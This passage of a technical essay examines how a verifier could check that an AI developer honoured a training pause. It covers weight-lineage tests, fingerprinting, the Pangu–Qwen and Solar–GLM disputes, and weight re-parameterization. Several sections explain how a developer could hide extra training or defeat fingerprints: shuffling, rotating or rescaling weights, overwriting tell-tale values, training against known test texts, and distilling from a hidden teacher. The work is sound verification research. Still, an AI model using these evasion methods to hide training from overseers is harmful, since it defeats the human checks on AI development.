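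Zhu and colleagues turn this into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would fit this well by chance. They shuffle the first model's hidden units 99 times and measure each shuffled copy's distance from the second model. If the models are unrelated, the original order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 distances, including its own, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming closest. If it does, the p-value is 0.01.

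This reasoning holds whatever data the models learned from and however the second model was produced, but it requires that the first model's training treated all hidden units alike, as Adam and plain gradient descent do. A training method that set each unit's learning rate according to its position would make the test invalid.

The shuffled copies also provide a baseline for weight distance. An earlier study by Xu and colleagues found raw distance unreliable because related models were sometimes farther apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues compared each distance with those of the shuffled copies, and this comparison separated related from unrelated pairs.

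With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01, and about one unrelated pair in a hundred will reach that value by chance. A faster version of the test removes this limit. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units have the same positions. A standard formula turns the correlation between positions into a p-value for each layer, and another combines these into a single p-value, which can be too small for a computer to store.

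Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests detected all 69. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | p-value, 99 shuffles | p-value, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (first generation) | Separate | 0.98 | 0.60 |
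| Amber | Separate | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Descendant | 0.01 | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Descendant | 0.01 | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Descendant | 0.01 | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest case. It descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, and Zhu and colleagues count 750 billion tokens of further training since Llama 2, presumably including Code Llama's. That is 37.5% of the number of tokens Meta used to train Llama 2, and the further training comes to about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × N × T formula.

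The faster version also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value under 10⁻³⁰⁷. The p-value for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same design but separate origins, was 0.57.

To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same method, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training, between 100 million and 18 billion tokens. The two versions of the test, and a variant that compares the units' activity instead of their weights, gave p-values from 0.06 to 0.93, so similar training alone didn't make the models look related.

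### Why the p-value doesn't track the amount of training

Vicuna 1.5 is a chat model made from Llama 2 with comparatively light fine-tuning. Its p-values in the table are the same as Llemma's. A verifier with only these results couldn't tell which of the two was trained on 750 billion more tokens.

The p-value measures how unlikely a resemblance is to arise by chance. With thousands of hidden units, even a faint resemblance is enough to rule out chance. The models in the table have 11,008 units in each layer. If the positions of the paired units had a correlation of only 0.1 in a single layer, that layer's p-value would be below 10⁻²⁵. A nearly untouched copy and a heavily retrained one both have p-values far below any threshold a verifier might choose.

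The correlation may weaken gradually as training continues, so a verifier could use it instead of the p-value. But they would need to know how quickly it weakens under the developer's training recipe, and the same problem limits estimates based on weight distance.

Suppose a developer says that its September model is a lightly repaired copy of its March snapshot. A lineage test would almost certainly find the two related whether 500 or 500,000 updates separated them. The result would support the claim that the September model comes from the same family, but not the claim that the repair was small.

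Finding no relationship would be more informative. If nobody had tampered with the weights, it would mean the developer had started the September model separately and the repair story was false. The verifier still wouldn't know when the training took place, because the developer could have finished that model before March. Tampering is also easy, since a developer can shuffle the hidden units after training. The next section covers a second version of the test, which Zhu and colleagues built for altered weights.

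The test also doesn't distinguish a descendant from a model with a shared ancestor, a limitation Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The developer might have saved a checkpoint in January, trained it until March to produce the snapshot, then gone back to the January checkpoint and trained a second, better model from it all summer. The snapshot and the second model would be closely related, although neither descends from the other.

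### Family trees and the direction of descent

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents MoTHer, a method for arranging a collection of models into family trees that link each model to those fine-tuned directly from it. It uses the distance between models' weights to find the links and a second statistic to find their direction.

In a tree of 21 models, weight distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links between two models. A pause verifier needs to measure the amount of training, but each link is a whole fine-tuning run, which could contain 500 updates or 50,000. Horwitz and colleagues built most of their trees themselves, with only some variation in the training settings, so one link usually stood for a similar amount of training, but a developer under a pause has no reason to keep its runs so regular.

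The correlation also doesn't show that distance was proportional to the number of links. If every fine-tuning run moved the weights by the same amount in a direction unrelated to the others, distance would grow with the square root of the number of links. Models one, two, three and four links apart would be 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2 units apart. Those distances correlate at 0.995 with the number of links, even though the fourth link adds only about a quarter as much distance as the first.

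Distance is the same in both directions, so MoTHer needs something else to tell parent from child. It uses kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers:

kurtosis = average of (w − mean)⁴ / (average of (w − mean)²)².

Ten weights, five at 0.01 and five at −0.01, have a kurtosis of 1. Changing one 0.01 to 0.03 and one −0.01 to −0.03 keeps the mean at zero but raises the kurtosis to 2.5. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each weight's distance from the mean, so the two larger weights have most of the influence.

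Horwitz and colleagues found that the kurtosis of a model's weights rises almost steadily when the model learns from broad data, as in most pretraining, and falls almost steadily when it specializes, as in most fine-tuning. They suggest that broad data pushes the weights toward more varied values, while a narrow task needs less variety. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis moved consistently in one direction across their models.

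MoTHer therefore works only if somebody already knows the stage of training. Suppose the September model has lower kurtosis than the March snapshot. The developer may have fine-tuned the snapshot, which lowered its kurtosis. Or the September model may be a pretraining checkpoint from January, and kurtosis rose as the developer trained it further to produce the snapshot. In that case, the developer did no training during the pause and only deployed an older model. To tell which happened, the verifier would need to know which kind of training separates the models, and that information would probably come from the developer.

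Horwitz and colleagues counted a link as correct only if MoTHer found both the connection and its direction. MoTHer got 94% of the links right in a collection of 105 fully fine-tuned image-recognition models from five families. The mistakes were all in two families, where kurtosis gave the wrong direction. Accuracy was 79% in a deeper tree of 121 models.

For models trained with LoRA, MoTHer replaces Euclidean distance with the rank of the weight delta. If two models differ from the same parent by matrices of rank 8 and 16, they differ from each other by a matrix of rank 24 at most. When LoRA ranks varied across models, MoTHer recovered every link, compared with 78% using Euclidean distance. When all the models used the same rank, it recovered 96%.

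MoTHer did nearly as well on five released versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose documentation describes how they descend from one another. Its one mistake was to identify version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3, when the two are siblings. Mistaking a model with a shared ancestor for a descendant is the kind of error that matters for a pause.

A verifier who can also see the suspected ancestor has a better chance of establishing lineage. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned the same model three times with the same settings, varying only the random seed. Each resulting model was closer to the parent than to its siblings. If the developer hands over its January checkpoint, the verifier can check whether the September model is closer to the January model or the March model. Unequal amounts of training could still distort the comparison.

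Kurtosis moves in one direction during each stage of training, but estimating the number of updates from it would also require knowing how fast it moves. Horwitz and colleagues used only whether one model's kurtosis was higher than another's, and even that comparison was sometimes wrong in two of their five fully fine-tuned families.

### Spectral signatures

Newer lineage tests look for features that training after the pretraining stage hardly changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use the way a matrix's strength is spread across its directions. They square each singular value, take the larger half of the results, and compute how quickly these values fall off. If the squared values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the larger half is 4 and 8, and the largest value outside it is 2. The statistic is then

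α = 1 + 2 / (ln(8/2) + ln(4/2)) ≈ 1.96.

Multiplying the matrix by a constant changes every squared singular value by the same factor, so α stays the same. Reordering the matrix's rows or columns doesn't change α either. Zhang and colleagues compute α for seven matrices in every layer, which gives a signature of 224 numbers for the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. They then compare how α rises and falls from layer to layer in two models.

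Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which other developers made from Llama 3.1 with extensive further training, both have an average α of about 2.85 across their matrices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining mostly determines the signature. They used it to assign 128 models to eight possible base models, and 126 of the assignments (98.44%) were correct.

The table shows how several models scored against Llama 2 7B, where 1 is a perfect match.

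| Model | Related to Llama 2 7B? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Six fine-tuned versions | Yes | 0.97–0.99 |
| Llama 2 7B with 50% of its weights deleted | Yes | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 7B with 70% of its weights deleted | Yes | 0.40 |
| LLaMA 7B (first generation) | No | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.77 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B v2 | No | 0.60 |

LLaMA 7B scored as more similar to Llama 2 than a pruned copy of Llama 2 did, although Meta trained the two generations separately. Their similar designs and probably similar training recipes may explain this. No single threshold would separate the related models in the table from the unrelated ones, so the signature is better for choosing the most likely parent from a list than for proving that a model has a parent at all. Unlike the shuffle test, it also doesn't provide a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would look at least this similar.

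The signature's stability makes it less useful for measuring training. Three models trained with RL scored 0.99, including Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which came from the unusually long ProRL runs described earlier. Adding random noise to every weight of Llama 2 7B, at the strongest of three settings, lowered the score only to about 0.98. A drop that small could come from noise or from training, and a long RL run might cause no visible drop.

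### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a lineage test that uses the order of a model's training data instead of comparing weights. Language models tend to retain text from late in training better than earlier text. If the developer shuffled the data, its order is random, so there is no reason for an unrelated model's outputs to favor the later texts.

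The tester measures the likelihood that the suspect model assigns to each training text, then checks whether these likelihoods rise with the text's position in the original run. Because the order was random, the tester can calculate exactly how often chance would produce such a correlation, as with hidden units. The test was applied to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, whose training order is public. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower.

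This approach might help with the problem of shared ancestors. Suppose again that the snapshot and the September model both come from the January checkpoint. The September model was never trained on the batches used to train the snapshot between January and March. A test using only those batches should therefore find no correlation between the September model and their order, but should still find one for a true descendant of the snapshot. The verifier would need the snapshot's data order, and extensive later training might erase the correlation.

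That fading could also roughly indicate how much training followed the snapshot. The correlation is a better measure of fading than the p-value, because testing more texts lowers the p-value even if the correlation stays the same. But the correlation would also depend on the learning rate and on how closely the new data resembles the old, so estimating an amount of training from it would again take reference runs with the developer's own recipe.

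### An audit that called for 45,737 updates

One recent case is closer to the pause verifier's task than any lineage test. The Robotic World Model is a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot, so that a control program can learn to walk without a physical robot. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), an independent researcher rebuilt the network and noticed that one stored value in the released checkpoint was much lower than the published training could explain.

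The simulator predicts the robot's next state and, for each prediction, a standard deviation that should express its uncertainty. The stored value helps set the range that this standard deviation can take. Because of the way the developers wrote their training objective, the expected error is

(prediction − truth)² + (standard deviation)²,

which is always smallest when the standard deviation is zero. Training therefore pushed the stored value steadily downward. Over 81 of Singh's own runs, it typically moved by 0.94 learning rates per update. Unlike ordinary weights, it moved almost in a straight line, so Singh could read it like a clock.

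Singh assumed that training began from the value in the released code and used the configured learning rate throughout. He also assumed that every update was as large as Adam allows, which he took to be 3.2 times the learning rate. On these assumptions, training needed at least 45,737 updates to reach the stored value. Singh notes in his later audit of the same system that the configuration file specifies 500 updates, the paper 2,500 and the checkpoint's label 5,000.

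The limit of 3.2 learning rates matches the unsafe formula in the original Adam paper. The sharper proven limit of 7.27 lowers the minimum to about 19,900 updates, and the simpler limit of 10 lowers it to about 14,500. Both minimums are still far above 5,000, so the correction doesn't remove the discrepancy. At the pace Singh observed in his runs, the change would have taken more than 150,000 updates.

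The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The simulator paper's first author told Singh that the released code differed by several revisions from the setup that trained the checkpoint. The developers could, for example, have started from an already trained model or a different initial value. Singh first called the release internally inconsistent, but withdrew that claim and now describes the discrepancy as a gap in documentation.

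A pause verifier would be in a stronger position because the hash commitment fixes the starting weights, so a developer couldn't explain a large change by saying that training began from different weights. The developer could still say that the learning rate was higher than the configuration file stated. To fit the change into 2,500 updates at the pace of Singh's runs, the learning rate would have to be about 60 times higher. Whether that is believable depends on the model and the method.

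Few models are likely to contain a value that moves so steadily. Singh found this one because the training objective had an unintended effect. A developer who knew about such a value could also overwrite it.

### Pangu and Qwen

In disputes between companies over a model's origins, people have used similarity scores without an agreed test. On July 4, 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Huawei. The analysis suggested that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from its competitor Alibaba.

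HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), measures the spread of the weights in four attention matrices in every layer, which gives each model a profile from its first layer to its last. Zhang (2025), writing for the technology site TMTPost, reported a correlation of 0.927 between the profiles of Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen. HonestAGI also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

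Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day. The lab said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, according to a Reuters story in The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder reports that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it.

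A correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models reach it. If weights tend to become more spread out in deeper layers, for instance, any two models will have somewhat similar profiles. The copyright notice doesn't prove that the weights were reused, since a company can use another's open-source code and still train its own weights.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the same models using spectral signatures. Pangu Pro MoE scored 0.91 against Qwen2.5-14B, 0.30 against the older Qwen1.5-14B and 0.04 against Llama 2 13B. The researchers describe Pangu Pro MoE as derived from Qwen2.5, which Huawei denies. The large gap between its scores supports a connection, but 0.91 is slightly lower than the 0.92 between the two separately trained Llama generations. A shared recipe within one company could explain the Llama result, but is a less obvious explanation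 for models from two competitors. The published comparisons make the accusation plausible but don't settle it.

Even proof that Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Qwen2.5-14B wouldn't show how much training Huawei had added. Pangu Pro MoE has about five times as many weights, so Huawei could have started from Qwen and still used a great deal of compute.

### Solar Open and GLM

The second dispute had a clearer outcome. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Solar Open's developer, the Korean company Upstage, was one of five teams in a government program that required them to train their models from scratch. The government was due to eliminate one team that month.

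Ko's main evidence concerned the LayerNorm weights, which adjust the scale of the numbers passing through a network. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found 96.8% similarity in certain parts of the two models.

That figure is less striking if it is a cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1, and most tend to stay positive. If the weights in each of two unrelated models had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, their cosine similarity would be about 0.97, because both lists consist mostly of numbers near 1.

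Shuffling one model's LayerNorm weights would test whether the similarity reflects only the shared average. If it does, the similarity would stay near 0.97. A sharp drop would mean that the weights also match position by position, and the two models might well have a common origin.

Upstage responded on January 2 with a public verification session in Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reported that its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied that Solar Open was a fine-tuned copy. The company also disclosed the model's entire training record. Digital Today reported that Upstage also addressed the borrowed code, saying it had used parts of an open-source codebase for running the model, under a license that permits this, and had since corrected the wording of the credit.

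The science ministry ordered an additional round of verification before its evaluation, according to KoreaTechDesk. The dispute ended with an official apology, which VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* attributes only to "the parties involved". Upstage could answer the accusation within a day because it had kept training records and wanted people to examine the model. A developer suspected of breaking a pause might have incomplete records, or good reasons not to show them.

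## Re-parameterized weights and tests that see through them

Subtracting the snapshot's weights from the later model's makes sense only if weights in the same position play the same role in both. A developer can break that match without any training by re-parameterizing the model, which means changing its weights in a way that preserves its outputs. This can make a lightly trained model look heavily trained, or unrelated to its snapshot.

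### One network, three sets of weights

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by an outgoing weight and adds the products. The incoming weights below come from the matrices in the opening example, with one row per unit.

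```
                   unit 1                  unit 2
                 incoming    outgoing    incoming    outgoing
snapshot       0.50  -0.20     0.40    0.10   0.30     0.20
later model    0.53  -0.20     0.40    0.10   0.26     0.20
swapped        0.10   0.26     0.20    0.53  -0.20     0.40
scaled         1.06  -0.40     0.20    0.20   0.52     0.10
```

The last two lines are re-parameterizations of the later model. Swapping the units, along with their outgoing weights, only changes the order of a sum. In the scaled version, the incoming weights are doubled and the outgoing weights are halved, so the changes cancel. All three versions of the later model give the same output for every input (0.204 when both inputs are 1), but their Euclidean distances from the snapshot are 0.05, 0.94 and 0.68.

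Swapping and scaling also raise the estimated minimum number of updates. If one update can move a weight by at most 0.01, the later model needs at least 4 updates, but the swapped version appears to need at least 50 and the scaled version at least 56. A verifier who relied on those figures could accuse an honest developer who had only reorganized a file.

### The main symmetries of a transformer

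A symmetry is a change to the weights that never affects the outputs. Modern language models are transformers, which have three main kinds of symmetry. Their layers contain feed-forward blocks, with hidden units like those above, and attention blocks, which let the model use earlier tokens when processing the current one. Each attention block has several parallel parts called heads.

The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, as the shuffle test assumes, and so is the order of the heads. For the hidden units in a single layer of Llama 2 7B, the number of possible orders has nearly 40,000 digits. Each layer also passes a list of 4,096 numbers to the next, and the order of that list is arbitrary as long as every matrix that uses it changes to match.

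Scaling works much as in the small network. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), Llama-style feed-forward blocks allow a separate scaling factor for each hidden unit, and attention heads allow similar scaling between pairs of matrices.

The third kind mixes a model's internal coordinates, for example by rotating them. An attention head compares tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix, and only their product matters. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that any invertible change to one can therefore be offset by a change to the other. Many models encode each token's position in a way that restricts which changes can be offset, though simple scaling still works. The head's value and output matrices can be changed in the same way without this restriction. The list of numbers passed between layers can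 also be rotated as a whole.

### Matching units before comparing

The verifier can't try every order, but it can pair up units that resemble each other. *Model Merging* (2026) describes matching units by their weights or by their activity on the same inputs. In the swapped network, the pairing is obvious because the second unit's incoming weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with those of the snapshot's first unit and −0.04 with those of the snapshot's second. Moving the units back restores the original delta exactly, because reordering involves no rounding.

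In a deep network, the order of the neurons in one layer affects the comparison of the next. A common method, from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), looks for the order that brings the two models closest together. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) explains that finding the best order is computationally intractable for deep networks, so the method improves one layer at a time until the match stops improving. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) uses a similar procedure, which will almost surely restore a shuffled copy of the same network but doesn't guarantee the smallest distance between two different networks.

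The smallest distance over all possible unit orders can't exceed the distance the weights really moved, so a minimum number of updates based on it is safe. An imperfect match may give a larger distance, which could make the minimum too high. The risk is probably low after a small repair, when each unit is still close to what it was before. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that weight matching failed in the first 80 or so epochs of training, but those networks were trained separately and had no common order to recover.

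### Quantities that a symmetry can't change

The verifier can compare invariants, which are quantities that a re-parameterization doesn't change, instead of trying to undo the re-parameterization. In the small network, the verifier can multiply each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and add the results across units. This gives 0.22 and −0.02 for the snapshot, and 0.232 and −0.028 for all three versions of the later model. But this reduces six weights to two numbers, which many other networks share.

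*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same idea for attention heads. It describes each head by the product of its query and key matrices and the product of its value and output matrices, since these two products fully determine what the head does.

### Four tests on altered models

The shuffle test of Zhu and colleagues, described in the previous section, fails if somebody reorders the hidden units after training. Their second test, for what they call the unconstrained setting, doesn't need the original order. In Llama-style feed-forward blocks, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, one from a "gate" matrix and one from an "up" matrix. The test pairs the units of two models using only the gate numbers, pairs them again using only the up numbers, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering moves both numbers together, so the pairings still agree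 for related models, while for unrelated models they should agree only by chance.

Zhu and colleagues define six transformations, which reorder, rotate or scale different parts of a model or replace its normalization weights. The table shows their results from comparing models altered in this way with the original Llama 2 7B. The first results column is for the faster version of the shuffle test.

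| Model | Shuffle test | Unconstrained test |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (descendant) | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna 1.5, altered | 0.69 | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llama 2 7B, altered | 0.52 | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| LLaMA 7B (separate) | 0.60 | 0.049 |

The unconstrained test doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results behaved like p-values across 141 unrelated pairs. Some unrelated pairs will score below 0.05 by chance, as LLaMA 7B did, so a verifier should use a much stricter threshold.

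The same transformations defeated HuRef, an earlier test based on products of weight matrices. Its three similarity scores for Vicuna fell from about 0.99 or higher to between 0.09 and 0.16, close to the scores of unrelated models. HuRef's products survive reordering, but they change when somebody rotates the model and replaces its normalization weights.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from the query and key matrices of a model's first eight layers. It multiplies the matrices in two ways, then takes the singular values of one product and the eigenvalues of the other. When the internal coordinates of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, were reordered, the absolute changes to its query weights added up to 2.7 million, but the fingerprint moved by only 0.0049. Mixing the coordinates inside the heads of all eight layers moved it by 0.0259. Both shifts are far below the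 threshold of 24 that separates related from unrelated models.

These experiments didn't test replacing the normalization weights, which would rescale parts of the query and key matrices and could change the fingerprint. A verifier could avoid this by multiplying the normalization weights into those matrices first.

The other two tests measure a model's activity instead of its weights. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of units that tend to be active together, then checks whether the groups' activity in two models rises and falls together on the same text. Reordered copies of three models scored at least 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. A second experiment, which added scaling, gave scores between 0.98 and 1.00. However, the method reports the best match among 4,096 pairs of groups, which can also raise the scores of unrelated models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, which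 come from different companies, scored 0.38, though Liu and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as strong.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each layer changes a model's internal state as the model processes 200 texts. Its fingerprint uses only the lengths of these changes and of the states themselves, which reordering and rotation don't affect. In a test of reordering that shuffled units, attention coordinates and the list of numbers passed between layers all at once, the score from directly comparing weights fell to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the fingerprint's score stayed at 0.997 for both.

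Tang and colleagues also trained two models to evade the fingerprint. This worked on texts the attacker knew, but similarity stayed above the 0.5 threshold on a separate set the attacker didn't have. A verifier using such a test should therefore keep its texts secret.

### Recovering the relationship but not the distance

These tests can show that an altered model is related to its snapshot, but their scores are poor measures of further training. The table compares models made from Llama 2 7B. Higher scores mean greater similarity, except for SELF, where they mean less. The FNF scores use the chat version of Llama 2 for comparison.

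| Model | Tokens of further training | SELF distance | FNF similarity | Trajectory similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.9998 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.46 | – | 0.9999 |
| Chinese-Llama 2 | 13 billion | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.9995 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 12.66 | 0.92 | 0.9993 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 12.71 | 0.83 | 0.9995 |

SELF separates the two most heavily trained models from the rest, so it may give a very rough indication of scale. But WizardMath is closer to Llama 2 than Vicuna is, despite about five times as much further training. Pruning Llama 2 to 1.3 billion weights moved the fingerprint by 23.3, nearly twice as far as Llemma's 700 billion tokens of further training did. Training the pruned model further reduced the distance to 16.8. In the FNF results, the least trained model has the lowest similarity, and the trajectory scores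 barely vary.

The unconstrained test is also insensitive to the amount of training. Zhu and colleagues replaced each of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward blocks, one at a time, with a randomly initialized block twice as wide, and trained it for 10,000 updates to reproduce the old block's outputs. The test still matched every new block to the corresponding block in Llama 2, with a score below 10⁻²⁶.

To estimate the amount of training, the verifier has to recover the original delta. The symmetry determines whether this is possible. If the weights were reordered, matching them correctly recovers the delta exactly.

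Scaling is harder because training also changes the size of a unit's weights, and the verifier can't tell how much of the change came from training. In the small network, the verifier could choose the scale for each unit that brings it closest to the snapshot. This gives a distance of about 0.032, whereas the weights moved by 0.05. The smaller distance still gives a valid lower bound on the number of updates, but an estimate based on it would be too low.

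Zhu and colleagues tried to find the rotation that best aligned two models' weight matrices. The method also aligned independent models, so a good fit was weak evidence that two models were related. A stricter check might estimate the rotation from one part of the model and test it on the rest. Even then, if the developer stored the rotated weights in BF16, rounding could shift a weight near 0.01 by up to 0.00003. This is ten times the size of a typical RL update, so rounding could hide the changes from a short run.

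If someone has mixed the coordinates inside an attention head, the verifier can still compare the query-key products, but these are on a different scale from the weights. In the first layer of Llama 2's chat version, fine-tuning changed the query matrix by 0.64 and the key matrix by 0.95, while their product changed by 15.0. The optimizer's limits apply to each matrix separately, so dividing 15.0 by either limit would not give a meaningful number of updates.

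### Who gains from re-parameterization?

Reordering, rotating or greatly rescaling a model's weights usually makes the model look further from its snapshot. A developer hiding extra training wants the model to look closer, so it has much less reason to make these changes than a developer accused of copying.

The developer might still prefer a meaningless comparison to an incriminating one. If it declared 500 updates but ran 500,000, it could re-parameterize the later model and blame the large distance on a file conversion. The excuse would be plausible because developers sometimes re-parameterize models for ordinary reasons, such as preparing them for low-precision hardware. The developer could also claim that an apparently unrelated model was a separate project finished before the pause.

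Small changes of scale can also help a cheating developer directly. In the small network, choosing the right scales reduces the distance from 0.05 to 0.032 without undoing any training. If the verifier always aligns the scales before measuring, and does the same for its reference runs, the developer gains nothing from rescaling.

### Requiring the snapshot's coordinates

A pause agreement could require the developer to submit the later model in the snapshot's coordinates, with the same unit order, scaling and rotation. This should be easy for an honest developer, because ordinary training doesn't reorder the units or rotate the model. The developer would usually only have to keep the file that the training program produced.

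If the developer deploys a converted version of the model, it could also submit the original file and the conversion program. The verifier would run the program and check that the result matches the deployed model. The developer could then no longer use file conversion to explain away differences in the weights, and the verifier would not have to guess what the developer did.

The verifier can partly check compliance by matching the units itself. If a different order brings the submitted model much closer to the snapshot, the developer has probably reordered the units. The developer would then have to explain the difference or supply the right file.

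The rule needs an exception for changes to a model's structure. Liu and colleagues give the example of Solar 10.7B, whose developers extended Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48. The extra layers have no positions of their own in the original file. Zhu and colleagues' test can help identify which parts correspond. It matched all 28 feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.2 3B to blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, the larger model that Meta pruned to make it. The developer would still have to account separately for any added or removed parts.

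Putting both models in the same coordinates makes the delta meaningful, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how much training took place. The developer could still have trained at a low learning rate or discarded other runs, and even a small delta can produce a large gain in ability.

A model trained from new random weights has no equivalent in the snapshot's coordinates, so the developer couldn't comply with the rule at all.

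## Distillation from a separately trained model

A developer can improve the snapshot a great deal with little further training by doing the long training on a different model and then distilling that model into the snapshot. Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Here the snapshot is the student, so the weight delta records the short distillation stage but none of the teacher's training.

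### Three ways to distill

In the simplest form of distillation, a teacher model generates answers and the developer trains a student model to imitate them. The developer needs only the text of the answers, so the teacher can be another company's model, queried over the internet.

The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Suppose the teacher gives "rises" 70%, "grows" 25% and "falls" 5%. Its written answer would contain only one of these words, but here the student learns to match all three figures. At each position in the text, the training program minimizes

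−Σ p_teacher × ln p_student,

summed over all possible tokens.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an AI company, scores each token by

ln p_teacher − ln p_student.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would give it 1%, the score is about −3.9, and the next update makes that token less likely. A 500-token answer gets 500 scores, instead of the single score common in RL. The student also gets feedback on its own mistakes, which rarely appear in the teacher's writing.

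### A hidden teacher or a fresh student

Suppose the developer trains a teacher from new random weights during the pause, then distills it into the snapshot. The later model descends from the snapshot, so a lineage test confirms the relationship, and the two files share the same coordinates. The developer can declare the number of updates truthfully, and repeating the declared run would confirm that number, because the declaration omits only the teacher.

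The developer could also train a descendant of the snapshot and use it to teach a model with fresh random weights. The later model would then get much of its ability from the snapshot but inherit none of its weights. A weight-based lineage test should find no relationship, which is correct under the test's definition of lineage. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent, even though one model learned from the other's outputs.

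The developer couldn't pass off a student trained from scratch as a small repair to the snapshot, just as it couldn't with any other unrelated model. It could claim a small repair much more plausibly if it used the separately trained model as a hidden teacher for the snapshot.

### A compute ledger

The ledger below uses invented figures. During the pause, a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOP training a teacher with 70 billion weights. The developer then improves the snapshot, which is the same size, with 350 updates of on-policy distillation, each on a batch of 4 million tokens. Each token takes 10 FLOP per weight, as in RL with a reference model, except that the teacher replaces the reference model. This final stage therefore takes about 10²¹ FLOP.

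| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Does it change the snapshot's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 10²⁵ | No |
| Student writes answers | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | No |
| Teacher grades them | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | No |
| Student trains on the grades | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Total | 1.0001 × 10²⁵ | |

Suppose the weight that moved most changed by 0.0004. With the Adam settings from the earlier 708-update example, that change requires at least 95 updates. At the true batch size, those updates take 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The bound is valid, but the developer's total is more than 60,000 times higher.

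Even if a perfect estimator returned all 350 updates and the verifier added the compute used for writing and grading, the estimate would miss 99.99% of the total. If the developer had declared 350 updates, the verifier would correctly conclude that the declaration was true.

The teacher affects the student's updates only through its outputs. If a teacher trained with a tenth of the compute gave the same probabilities, the student would end up with the same weights. The delta therefore can't show how much compute the developer used to train the teacher, or when. If the developer trained the teacher before the pause, using 10²⁵ FLOP to do so broke no rule, and only the final stage counts.

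### Deltas of distilled students

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how far distillation moves a model's weights. Yu and colleagues took two teachers, JustRL and DeepScaleR, which other groups had made by applying RL to the same 1.5-billion-weight model, and distilled each back into that original model. The table gives the Euclidean length of each delta as a share of the original weights' length.

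| Model | JustRL | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after RL | 0.497% | 0.073% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 0.117% | 0.049% |
| Student, trained on the teacher's answers | 0.719% | 0.828% |

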